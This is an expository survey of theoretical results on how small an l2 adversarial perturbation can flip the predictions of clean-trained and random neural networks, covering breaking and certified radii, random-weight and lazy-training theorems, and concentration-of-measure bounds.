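# How small an l2 perturbation breaks a clean-trained network: scaling with input dimension and number of features

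## What is being bounded, and in which direction

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that very small alterations can change a trained neural network's prediction, and in 2022 *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir) still described the reason as unclear. An image made up of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and an alteration is a vector added to it. The vector's Euclidean length, or l2 norm, measures the alteration's size. It is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries. For networks trained only on unaltered data, theorists have tried to work out how short this vector can be and still change the prediction, and whether its length depends on d or on the number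 of separate features in the data.

### The minimal perturbation and the two error rates

A classifier f gives an input x one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score is enough. The labels y are +1 and −1, and the prediction is the sign of f(x). The minimal perturbation at x is the length of the shortest vector δ such that x and x + δ get different predictions. This is the distance from x to the decision boundary, the set of points where two classes tie for the top score.

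*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) uses nearly the same definition to measure image classifiers, but it requires the predicted label to differ from the true label, so an input that the network already misclassifies has a minimal perturbation of zero. It also requires every pixel of x + δ to stay between 0 and 1. The theorems on trained networks drop this pixel constraint, which can lower the minimum but not raise it.

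Clean training fits a network to the original data alone, while adversarial training perturbs the examples during training and fits the network to the perturbed versions. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) defines two error rates for a trained network. The clean error is the probability that sign(f(x)) differs from y on a fresh input. The robust error at radius τ is the probability that some δ of length at most τ makes sign(f(x + δ)) differ from y. The two are equal at τ = 0, and the robust error never decreases as τ grows, because a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one.

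So robust error describes how the sizes of minimal perturbations are distributed over the inputs. If the robust error at τ is one half, then half of all inputs are misclassified under some perturbation of length τ or less, and if it is close to 1, nearly all of them are.

### Two opposite uses of "lower bound"

Suppose a theorem shows that a clean-trained network has robust error close to 1 at every attack radius τ ≥ τ0. Although τ0 is a lower limit on the attack radius in the theorem, it is an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. Nearly every input has a flipping perturbation no longer than τ0, but the theorem doesn't rule out one a thousand times shorter. Proving the result at τ0 alone is enough, since robust error never falls as the radius grows. Such a τ0 is a breaking radius. Attack algorithms also supply breaking radii because, as Scionis and colleagues point out, any successful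 attack returns a distance at least as large as the true minimum.

The main theorem of Allen-Zhu and Li on clean training has exactly this form, but a corollary in their appendix words it ambiguously. The corollary says that clean training gives 0.01% accuracy against perturbations of radius "≤" a stated value. Their proof shows that the network fails at some radius no larger than that value, not at every such radius, since the same network is almost perfectly accurate at radius zero. The matching line on adversarial training uses "≥", where the proof shows that the network withstands perturbations up to a radius at least as large as the value stated there.

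A certificate gives a lower bound on the minimal perturbation. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) starts from a number L such that, within distance ε of x, the score vector moves at most L times as far as the input does. If the top two scores differ by g, the smallest change to the score vector that makes them equal moves each by g/2, a total distance of g/√2. Hence if εL is less than g/√2, no perturbation of length ε or less can change the prediction, and ε is called a certified radius.

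An attack and a certificate together bracket the size of the smallest perturbation that breaks a network, sometimes loosely. For one test image and a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Avant and Morgansen certify a radius of 0.0042, while the better of their attacks needs a perturbation of 2.6. The true value could be anywhere between the two, which differ by a factor of about 600. The attack distances, called "lower bounds" in the caption to these results, are upper bounds, as they are correctly labelled in the running text.

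The theoretical papers often prove both kinds of bound, but for different networks. Vardi and colleagues prove a certified radius for a network they construct by hand and a breaking radius for the networks that training produces. Nearly all of these theorems give orders of growth. "Of order √d" means between two fixed multiples of √d once d is large. Because those multiples are usually unspecified, such a theorem does not give a number for any particular network.

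### The network and the first-order estimate

Most of the theory concerns the two-layer ReLU network,

N(x) = Σ_j v_j · max(0, w_j·x + b_j).

Each neuron j takes a weighted sum of the input, adds a bias b_j, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then sums the neurons' outputs, weighted by v_j. Vardi and colleagues train all of these parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li fix the output weights at 1, pair the neurons so that f(−x) = −f(x), and raise the biases on a schedule they chose, so their set-up is more artificial than it looks from the formula.

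The set of active neurons usually stays the same close to a given x, so the network is linear there, with gradient equal to the sum of v_j·w_j over the active neurons. A network with thousands of neurons can therefore still have a small gradient at x if most of them are inactive there.

This suggests a quick way to estimate the minimal perturbation. Replace f by its linear approximation, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ. To bring this to zero, the product ∇f(x)·δ must equal −f(x), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no δ shorter than

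|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

can manage it. A step of exactly that length along the gradient (downhill if f(x) is positive, uphill if it is negative) does. The numerator is the margin, the amount by which the network prefers its current answer. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) derives the same ratio for general norms and notes that it is exact for a linear model. With several classes, *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) takes the score gap between the correct class and each rival, divides it by the length of the difference between their gradients, and keeps the smallest result.

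For a nonlinear model, the ratio is an estimate that can be too high or too low. It is too high for the one-input network f(t) = 1 − 10·max(0, t − 0.1) at t = 0. The second term is inactive there, so the gradient is zero and the estimate is infinite, but the output turns negative as soon as t passes 0.2. The estimate is too low when a neuron that contributes most of the gradient switches off partway along the step, so that the output stops falling before it reaches zero.

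The first of these errors is called gradient masking when it affects a whole network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines it as the condition in which a network's gradients are of no use for finding adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) lists some causes, including layers that have no derivative (such as one that rounds pixel values), training methods that make the gradient vanish numerically, and changes to the shape of the loss around each data point. CLEVER is a score that estimates a lower bound on the minimal perturbation from gradients at many points near the input. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and showed that masking makes the score too high. *On Extensions of CLEVER* replies that sampling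 so many nearby points will probably escape the masked region. That may be true, but a certificate requires a guaranteed bound.

This may not matter much for clean-trained networks. The first-order term dominated the others in the experiments of *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), and several known causes of masking are added as defences. The estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to scaling, but it is not a bound. An attack that repeats the linearised step until the prediction changes does give a valid upper bound on the smallest perturbation, because it stops at a point that the network misclassifies. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) examines why one such attack, DeepFool, can miss the shortest perturbation, but the upper bound holds even when it does.

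### Two models of data

A theorem about features requires data with a known number of them. Let K be the total number of features and s the number present in each input.

In the sparse coding model, each input is a combination of a few vectors from a fixed dictionary, plus noise: x = Mz + ξ. The K columns of M are the dictionary vectors, or feature directions, z holds the coefficients, most of which are zero, and ξ is the noise. The usual motivation is images, text and speech; a picture, for example, contains only a few of the many things that pictures can contain. Allen-Zhu and Li take K = d perpendicular unit vectors, so the number of features equals the input dimension in their main setting, though they add that the results extend to fewer features than dimensions. About s coefficients are nonzero, with s at most d^0.499, a little under √d. Each nonzero coefficient has a random sign and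 a size between 1/√s and 1, and the signal Mz has length of order 1. The noise may be longer than the signal by any constant factor. The label is the sign of Σ w*_i·z_i, where all the weights w*_i have comparable size, so every feature has roughly equal influence on the label.

The cluster model is the case s = 1. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) place K labelled centres in d-dimensional space, each of length √d and nearly perpendicular to the others. To generate an input, they pick a centre at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, at most 1, in each coordinate. At σ = 1 the noise is about as long as the centre. K is limited because the centres must be nearly perpendicular. It can reach roughly √d with randomly placed centres and σ = 1, and can approach d with exactly perpendicular centres and much weaker noise (σ = 1/√d),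 in both cases up to logarithmic factors. Vardi and colleagues had earlier treated each training point as its own centre, with no noise.

The letter k stands for s in Allen-Zhu and Li, for K in Frei and colleagues, and for the number of neurons in Vardi and colleagues. Comparing "√d/k²" from the first with "√(d/k)" from the second therefore means comparing formulas in two different variables.

### Relative size, and a linear classifier in full

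The two data models also differ in scale, with sparse coding inputs of length of order 1 and cluster inputs of length of order √d. Multiplying every input by √d and dividing the first-layer weights by √d leaves the network's predictions unchanged but makes every minimal perturbation √d times longer. When d = 10,000, a perturbation of length 1 is about as long as a sparse coding input but only about 1% as long as a cluster input. Perturbation sizes can therefore be compared between the papers only as relative sizes, meaning the perturbation's norm divided by the input's norm. Vardi and colleagues observe that inputs on a sphere of radius √d are at most of order √d apart, and that moving an input onto one that the network puts in the other class always flips the prediction. So for any classifier that predicts both classes, the smallest relative perturbation that flips a prediction is at most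 of order 1.

Experimenters sometimes report relative sizes directly. According to *DeepFool* (2015), a perturbation about 1,000 times smaller than the image was enough to fool the best networks of the time. Preprocessing can raise the relative size without changing the network's robustness, because subtracting the average image from every picture shortens the inputs but not the perturbations.

The simplest calculation in the subject concerns a linear classifier that weighs all K features equally. Let u_1, …, u_K be perpendicular unit vectors with labels y_i = ±1, and let

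f(x) = w·x, with w = Σ y_i·u_i.

Since w is a sum of K perpendicular unit vectors, its length is √K. On the clean input x = u_j the output is y_j, so the classifier is correct with margin 1. The model is linear, so the first-order estimate is exact and the minimal perturbation has length 1/√K. A step of that length lands on the decision boundary, and any longer step in that direction crosses it. Here the breaking radius equals the certified radius, which almost never happens with a real network.

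The perturbation δ = −y_j·w/K shifts the input by 1/K along each of the K feature directions, always towards the wrong answer. With K = 100, the weight vector has length 10, each feature moves by 0.01, and the perturbation has length 0.1, or 10% of the input's length. With K = 10,000, the weight vector has length 100, each feature moves by 0.0001, and the perturbation has length 0.01, or 1% of the input's length. Each feature changes very little, but the classifier adds up K changes that all favour the wrong answer. This never happens with clean inputs, which have only one feature each.

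Having s features in each input changes little. If each has size 1/√s and a random sign, f(x) is a sum of s such terms, so the margin is still typically of order 1 whatever s is. The weight norm is still √K, so a perturbation of order 1/√K still flips the prediction. The input dimension matters only as an upper limit on the number of perpendicular features.

The two groups scale their inputs differently in this calculation. Allen-Zhu and Li, with inputs of length about 1 and K = d, get a perturbation of order 1/√d. Frei and colleagues, with inputs of length about √d, get a gradient of order √(K/d) and a perturbation of order √(d/K). Dividing by the input norm gives 1/√K in both cases. This conversion matters most when K and d grow together. Suppose K = √d in the cluster model, ignoring constants. At d = 10,000 the perturbation has length 10 on inputs of length 100, and at d = 100 million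 it has length 100 on inputs of length 10,000. The classifier seems ten times more robust in absolute terms, even though the perturbation has shrunk from 10% to 1% of the input length.

A ReLU network can avoid this weakness by giving each feature its own neuron with a threshold of ½, as in N(x) = Σ 2·y_i·max(0, u_i·x − ½). On the input u_j, only neuron j is active and the output is y_j. A perturbation shorter than ½ cannot switch neuron j off or any other neuron on, so ½ is a certified radius for every K. The linear classifier's radius is only 0.01 at K = 10,000. Frei and colleagues build a network of this kind for noisy clusters and prove that flipping its output takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. For sparse coding data, where the coefficients are smaller, Allen-Zhu and Li show that thresholds protect against any perturbation of smaller order than 1/√s, which is still much larger than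 1/√K when s is much smaller than K. Robust networks therefore exist for both kinds of data. For clustered data, one account of clean training is that gradient descent still ends up closer to the linear sum, because maximising the margin makes the network respond to all the clusters at once.

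## The view that input dimension sets the size, because networks are nearly linear near their random start

Since 2020, a series of theorems has shown that for nearly every draw of random weights, an untrained network's prediction at an input x can be flipped by some perturbation of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the input dimension. The theorems assume nothing about features, clusters or labels, and they hold for almost any x chosen independently of the weights. Training usually starts from such random weights. If training changes them only slightly, the network remains vulnerable to perturbations this small, and the size of the smallest one depends on the input dimension whatever the data contain.

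### Why a random direction is fragile

In a random linear classifier f(x) = w·x, the d weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, so ‖w‖ is close to 1. If the input is scaled so that ‖x‖ = √d, the output is Gaussian with variance 1, because most of the d products in w·x cancel. The smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class has length |w·x|/‖w‖, which is of order 1, or of order 1/√d relative to the length of the input.

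Geometrically, the size of the minimal perturbation relative to the input is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between w and x. If w pointed along x, the perturbation would have to be as long as the input. In high dimension, however, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so for a random w the relative size is typically around 1/√d. This is 3.6% at d = 784, the number of pixels in an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 0.26% for a colour photograph 224 pixels square.

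Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that ‖x‖/√d is essentially the smallest distance possible, because a random linear classifier needs a perturbation of that order. A theorem that covers such classifiers therefore can't guarantee a smaller one. This doesn't show that other networks withstand smaller perturbations.

### One gradient step on a random two-layer network

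The argument carries over to a nonlinear network if the network is close enough to linear. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved this for

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j · ψ(w_j·x),

where m is the width (the number of neurons), each a_j is +1 or −1 at random, and each w_j is drawn like w above. The activation function ψ is the nonlinear function that every neuron applies, such as ReLU. The input again has length √d.

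The output is of order 1. Each w_j·x is Gaussian with variance 1, so each neuron contributes a number of order 1 with a random sign. A sum of m such numbers is typically of order √m, which the factor 1/√m cancels. For ReLU, the variance of the output is 1/2.

The gradient, (1/√m) Σ_j a_j · ψ′(w_j·x) · w_j, also has length of order 1. It is a sum of up to m vectors of length about 1 with random signs, again divided by √m. For ReLU, ψ′ equals 1 for the active half of the neurons and 0 for the rest, so the squared length averages 1/2. The weights also determine which neurons are active, but only through the part of each w_j that lies along x. Bubeck and his co-authors discard this part, and the remainder, which is independent of it, already gives the gradient the length they need.

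The first-order estimate |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is therefore of order 1 for inputs of length √d. In a wide ReLU network, its median is about 0.67 at both d = 100 and d = 1,000,000.

That estimate is not a bound, so the proof has to show that the gradient barely changes over the distance moved. When ψ is smooth, the second derivatives of f control how fast the gradient changes. Along a fixed direction u, the second derivative of f is of order 1/d, because it is built from the squares (w_j·u)², each about 1/d, with random signs. In the worst direction, it is about 1/√d. A move of length R therefore changes the gradient by at most about R/√d, up to logarithmic factors, which is negligible when R is of order 1. The linear approximation fails only when R is comparable to √d, the length of the input.

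ReLU needs separate treatment because the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. Few neurons switch, because the perturbation changes w_j·x by only about R/√d, while w_j·x is of order 1. Bubeck and colleagues bound the probability that a given neuron switches by roughly R·√(2 log d/d), which is about 4% for R = 1 and d = 10,000.

If the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its length during a step along it, the output changes by within a tenth of the predicted amount. The proof picks a step whose predicted effect is at least ten times |f(x)|, so the output changes sign even with an error of that size.

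For smooth activations, the theorem holds for any width from a constant up to nearly exponential in d. For ReLU, the width must be at least of order d·log² d and at most about exp(d^0.24). If the permitted failure probability is γ, the perturbation is no longer than a constant times √log(1/γ). Covering 99.99% of weight draws instead of 90% therefore doubles this bound but doesn't change its dependence on d.

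In experiments on untrained networks, Bubeck and colleagues looked for the smallest gradient step that flips the output. Both the step and the gradient's length stayed roughly constant as d and the width varied. With one hidden layer and d and the width both above 50, the output flipped within the search range for all 10,000 sampled inputs. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but they needed larger d and width before the output flipped for every input.

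They add that for ReLU, a step along Σ a_j·w_j would work as well as a step along the gradient. That direction doesn't depend on x, so adding or subtracting one fixed vector changes the network's prediction on most inputs, as one would expect if the network were close to a single linear function.

### How far the result extends

The first theorem of this kind came a year earlier, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020). It covers ReLU networks of any constant depth in which the ratio of each layer's width to the previous layer's goes to zero as d grows. The attack is gradient flow, which follows the gradient continuously instead of taking one step, and it flips the sign of the output along a path of length of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

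Their proof allows the gradient to change along the path, provided it stays long. In a narrowing random layer, any fixed fraction of the incoming connections is enough to reach every direction in the layer's output. The gradient therefore keeps at least a constant length as long as a fixed fraction of the neurons stays active, however they switch along the path. Since the output starts no larger than about √log d (with ‖x‖ = √d), a path with length of that order is enough to bring it through zero.

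Daniely and Schacham prove as a corollary that, for any input distribution and most draws of the weights, most inputs have a nearby adversarial example. They contrast this with theorems that derive fragility from the geometry of the data and so apply to every classifier. Their result attributes fragility to the network, and it holds even when some other classifier is robust. They consider these cases the interesting ones, because people do the same tasks without being fooled. Sparse coding data and clustered data are both examples, since robust networks exist for them.

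*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removed the narrowing condition. For constant depth, it is enough for each layer's width to be polynomial in every other layer's width. The breaking radius is again a constant times ‖x‖/√d, but the constant grows exponentially with depth. Much of that growth probably comes from the proof technique. With ℓ hidden layers, the proof bounds the output above by a constant times 2^ℓ and the gradient's length below by 1/2^(ℓ+1). At ℓ = 6 the ratio of these bounds is 8,192 times that constant, while the measured steps at that depth did not grow with d.

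Very deep random networks behave differently. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if a random ReLU network has at least d³ layers, all of a suitably large width, then with probability at least 0.9 its output is nearly the same number for every input of length 1. The sign never changes, so there are no adversarial examples. This happens because each ReLU layer reduces the angle between inputs. Two perpendicular inputs leave the first layer of a very wide network about 71 degrees apart, and after enough layers all inputs point almost the same way.

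This case shows why the argument needs the gradient to be nearly constant. In a ReLU network without biases, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, and with random weights the gradient's direction at any given x is uniformly random, however deep the network is. The first-order estimate is therefore still near ‖x‖/√d, yet no perturbation flips the sign. The gradient is large, but it changes too quickly for its effect to build up over a step. This is useless as a defence, because the network gives every input the same label. At d = 784, a depth of d³ is about 480 million layers. The behaviour at depths between a constant and d³ was left open.

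The upper limit on width turned out to be unnecessary. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, let the width grow arbitrarily fast and allow almost any continuous activation function. They show that f is nearly linear along the gradient, the only direction the attack uses, rather than in a whole ball around x. Their theorem rules out the possibility, left open by the earlier limits, that exponentially wide networks might be more robust. It also covers the infinite-width limit, in which the network becomes a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian). To make the success probability approach 1, they multiply ‖x‖/√d by a factor that grows without limit, though as slowly as one wishes.

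*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest decision boundary, which holds with high probability in the same infinite-width limit. The paper starts with the l1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the input's entries, and extends the bound to other norms, including l2.

Montanari and Wu also point out that the input's scale matters for activations other than ReLU. Suppose each neuron outputs max(0, t − 1), which is zero until the input t passes 1. If x is much shorter than √d, every neuron is off and a small perturbation changes nothing. But at ‖x‖ = √d, about 16% of the neurons are on and the theorem applies. A threshold on its own therefore doesn't protect a network whose weights point in random directions. The robust networks built by hand for clusters and sparse features use thresholds, but they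 also align each neuron with one feature.

### Convolutional networks

All of these results concern fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives the whole input. Most networks for images have used convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. These layers have far fewer independent random weights, and the earlier proofs don't apply to them directly.

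Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, gives a short argument from symmetry. Suppose the input x has n positions with p values at each, so that d = np. Applying the same rotation to all n of the p-dimensional vectors doesn't change the distribution of a random first layer, so the network's output on x has the same distribution as its output on any rotated copy. If the activations are odd, meaning ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), and p is even, then half of these copies have positive outputs and half have negative ones. In high dimension, nearly every rotation is very close to any given set that fills half the space of rotations. So x is almost certainly close to an input whose output has the opposite sign.

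Only the first layer has to be random in this version. The rest of the network can have any depth, any width and any weights chosen independently of the first layer, as long as its activations are odd functions. For ReLU networks, Daniely's result requires every layer to be random and the depth to be constant. Neither version gives an algorithm for finding the perturbation.

The guaranteed relative size is of order 1/√p for the worst inputs and 1/√(p·min(p, n)) for typical ones. The typical size equals 1/√d only if n is at most p. A colour photograph has p = 3 values per position and tens of thousands of positions, n. With p this small, the radius in the theorem is larger than the l2 norm of the image, so the theorem gives no information.

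Daniely and Mehalel recover the full ‖x‖/√d, with d counting all the input values, provided most of those values are not close to zero. A single gradient step finds the perturbation with probability at least 0.95. The proof has the same three parts as the two-layer one. In the last part, the output is at most a, and the gradient has length at least C at x and changes by no more than C/3 within distance 2a/C. The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3, and following it for a distance 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a. The difficult part is showing that a random convolution doesn't stretch any input too much. They split the input into frequencies, which a convolution processes separately, so each piece has dimension at most 2p and standard results on random matrices apply.

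They assume constant depth, a smooth activation (though they conjecture that ReLU works too), and a number of channels that never grows much from one layer to the next. Image networks commonly turn three colour channels into dozens in the first layer, so neither convolutional theorem quite describes an ordinary image classifier, even one with random weights.

### Training that barely moves the weights

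Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, extend the argument from random networks, which have learned nothing, to trained ones. They study the lazy regime, in which each neuron's weight vector ends training within C₀/√m of where it started, for some constant C₀. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent can fit data and generalise in this regime if the network is wide enough.

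Their scaling differs from the one above. Inputs have length 1 and each initial weight vector has length about √d, so the output is still of order 1 but the gradient has length of order √d. With C₀ = 10, d = 784 and m = 100,000, a weight vector of length 28 may move by only 0.03, about 0.1% of its length.

Learning is still possible because the neurons can move together. Each one can change the network's output by at most (1/√m)·(C₀/√m) = C₀/m, so all m can change it by C₀, which is enough to fit the labels. The effect on the gradient is much smaller relative to its length, which is of order √d. Moving the weights directly contributes a change of at most C₀. It can also switch neurons on or off at x, but the number that switch is at most of order √m out of m. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient's length stays at least √d/4 while the output stays bounded by a constant.

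They prove that for any input x of length 1, with high probability over the random start, a single gradient step of length of order 1/√d flips the prediction of every network in the lazy regime at once. Because the theorem covers all these networks at once, it applies to any trained weights in that regime, whatever the data or algorithm, including weights produced by adversarial training. As a corollary, the robust error is at least 0.9 for any data distribution on the unit sphere, at a radius of 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no prediction, so the result also covers rescaled copies of lazy networks.

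The width must lie between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). At d = 784, the lower limit is about 9 million neurons, while exp(d^0.24) is only about 140. If the unspecified constant were 1, no width would satisfy both conditions until d reached roughly 3 million. The size of C₀ is also a problem, because the bound on the output includes it, and dividing C₀ = 10 by a gradient of √784/4 = 7 gives a perturbation longer than the input. So for networks of ordinary size, the evidence has to come from experiment.

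### The experiment on downsampled digits

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, using 12,665 MNIST images for training and 2,115 for testing. They shrank the images to get seven input dimensions d, from 25 to 784. Widths were 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and C₀ was 10, 20, 30 or 40. They trained on clean images and stopped if any neuron's weights left the permitted ball. Every network had a test error below 1%. For each test image, they found the smallest step along the gradient that flipped the prediction, and averaged the results over five runs.

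With C₀ = 10, the gradient's length grew roughly as √d, and the perturbation's relative size fell roughly as 1/√d, which is a factor of about 5.6 between 25 and 784 dimensions. At width 100,000, the perturbation grew with C₀ because its length is the gradient's length times the necessary step size, and both grew. These breaking radii come from one-step attacks, so some of the rise with C₀ could reflect a gradient that no longer points the shortest way to the boundary. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this attack. Shrinking an image also removes detail, so the number of features may have fallen along with d.

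A further experiment used adversarial training and a stronger attack of many small steps, with inputs scaled to length 1. After each update, the researchers pushed the weights back into the permitted ball. For width 1,000 and a permitted movement of 0.316 (C₀ = 10), accuracy under attack dropped sharply at a perturbation of about 5/√d. Slightly above that size it was zero, and below it the networks held up. The threshold is easier to judge in numbers:

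| Input dimension d | 5/√d, as a fraction of the input's length |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.25 |
| 784 | 0.18 |

The scaling matches the theorem, but a perturbation of 18% is not tiny, and at d = 25 the perturbation has the same l2 norm as the image. Adversarial training probably raised these figures above what clean training would give.

They then fixed d = 784 and the perturbation size at 0.2, and varied the width m and how far the weights could move from their start. Accuracy under attack was close to zero while the weights stayed within about 25/√m of their start. Just outside that radius, training produced networks that resisted the attack completely. At width 1,000 the radius is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's initial length of 28.

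### Trained networks are not random

Feature learning is the main reason to doubt that these theorems describe ordinary training. In the lazy regime, each neuron barely turns from its random starting direction, whereas in the training that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse, for example, neurons turn towards particular features. Bartlett and colleagues say it is an open question whether trained networks stay nearly linear and so are fragile for the same reason.

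The lazy-regime theorem resolves part of this doubt. It shows that a network can learn a task, generalise well, and still be as fragile as a random one, and that no choice of training algorithm helps while the weights stay in the ball. It doesn't show that ordinary training keeps them there, and the last experiment suggests that the ball is easy to leave. Wang and colleagues infer that robustness may require going beyond the lazy regime. Robustness is possible outside the ball, but the robust networks found there came from adversarial training, so clean training may leave the ball without making a network robust.

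Networks trained without limits on how far their weights move provide a little evidence. Daniely and Schacham trained ReLU networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to separate even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled the images to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d is 1, and used gradient descent to search for adversarial examples near 1,000 of them. For most of these images, they found one within a few units. This agrees with the predicted order of magnitude, but they tested only one value of d, so we can't tell from this whether the perturbation shrinks as 1/√d or doesn't depend on d.

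For any ReLU network without biases, the first-order estimate of the perturbation's size relative to the input is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the input. Random weights make this cosine about 1/√d, and lazy training can raise it only to a constant multiple of that, where the constant grows with C₀. Feature learning can escape this limit if it turns the gradient towards the data. For the linear classifier that weighs K perpendicular features equally, the cosine is 1/√K. With K = 100 and d = 10,000, this is 0.1, about ten times the typical cosine for a random direction.

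## The view that the data's geometry makes small perturbations unavoidable for any classifier

While the theorems on random weights attribute fragility to the network, three papers from 2018 attribute it to the space that the data occupy. Each derives a breaking radius that applies to every classifier, whatever its architecture or training. For some kinds of data, this radius shrinks as 1/√d relative to the input's l2 norm. If real data were of that kind, better training could do little to reduce the fragility. The argument mostly fails for sparse or clustered data, although part of it still applies when there is noise within a cluster.

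### Concentration of measure on the sphere

If a point is chosen uniformly at random from the unit sphere in d dimensions, the squares of its coordinates sum to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size. For large d, each coordinate is close to Gaussian with that standard deviation. We can treat the first coordinate as the point's height. At d = 10,000 the standard deviation is 0.01, so 99.7% of the sphere lies at heights between −0.03 and 0.03, in a thin band around the equator.

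In three dimensions, a polar cap that covers 1% of the sphere is a small disc around the pole, starting at a height of 0.98. In 10,000 dimensions it starts at 0.023, because a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. A point on the equator is then 0.023 from the cap. By symmetry, 99% of all points lie above a height of −0.023, so they are within about 0.047 of the cap.

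By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, among all sets that cover a given share of the surface, a cap has the least area within any given distance of it. So at least 99% of this sphere lies within 0.047 of any set that covers 1% of it, whatever the set's shape. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. As d grows, almost every point lies within a distance of order 1/√d of any set that covers a fixed share of the sphere.

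### From a few errors to a nearby error for most inputs

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) take the set to be the points a classifier gets wrong. Their data lie uniformly on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, and the task is to identify which sphere a point is on. Every point on the inner sphere has the same true label, so moving from a correctly classified point to a misclassified one on that sphere flips the prediction.

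If the classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian variable falls with probability p. The approximate values are:

| Share of the inner sphere misclassified | d = 500 | d = 10,000 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
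| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 | 0.060 | 0.015 |

Making errors ten million times rarer moves the nearest one only 2.6 times further away.

Trained networks came close to this limit. At d = 500, Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors among 20 million test points. When they searched along the inner sphere, they still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, with training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum the theorem allows.

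The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and a classifier can avoid errors entirely on this data. One that checks whether a point's length exceeds 1.15 is always right, and no perturbation smaller than 0.15 changes its answer in any dimension. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with squared activations, which found an error-free solution when given unlimited data. When trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but the search still found errors, and well over half of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect solution requires.

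The distance of 0.18 is also longer than the 0.15 needed to flip the perfect classifier, so it is less alarming than it looks. The perfect classifier flips in the gap between the spheres, where there are no data, so this flip is not a mistake. At an error rate of one in a billion, the bound drops below 0.15 only when d exceeds about 1,600.

### Bounds that hold even for perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, drop the need for errors and assume instead that each class is spread out. Several classes share the unit sphere, and V is the highest density of one class relative to the uniform density. Suppose the classifier assigns that class to no more than half of the sphere. Then a random input from the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within distance ε along the surface, with probability at least

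1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

In the proof, the region that the classifier assigns to other classes covers at least half of the sphere, so nearly every point is within ε of it. The points further away make up at most √(π/8)·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere, and they have at most V times that probability under the class's distribution.

At d = 10,000 and V = 1, an ε of 0.029 covers 99% of inputs. If the class is a million times denser somewhere (V = 10⁶), this rises only to 0.060, because the radius depends on the logarithm of V. For large V the radius is about √(2 ln V/d), so it stops shrinking with d only if V grows exponentially with d. If V = exp(d/50), for instance, the bound is useless for ε below about 0.2 in every dimension.

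A small perturbation that crosses a decision boundary doesn't always fool the classifier. Suppose one class is uniform over the northern hemisphere of a high-dimensional sphere and the other over the southern. A perfect classifier puts its boundary at the equator, which is close to almost every point, but crossing the equator changes the true class too. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, note that the usual definitions of an adversarial example nearly coincide when small perturbations leave the true label unchanged. In the hemisphere example the definitions differ, because small perturbations can change the true label.

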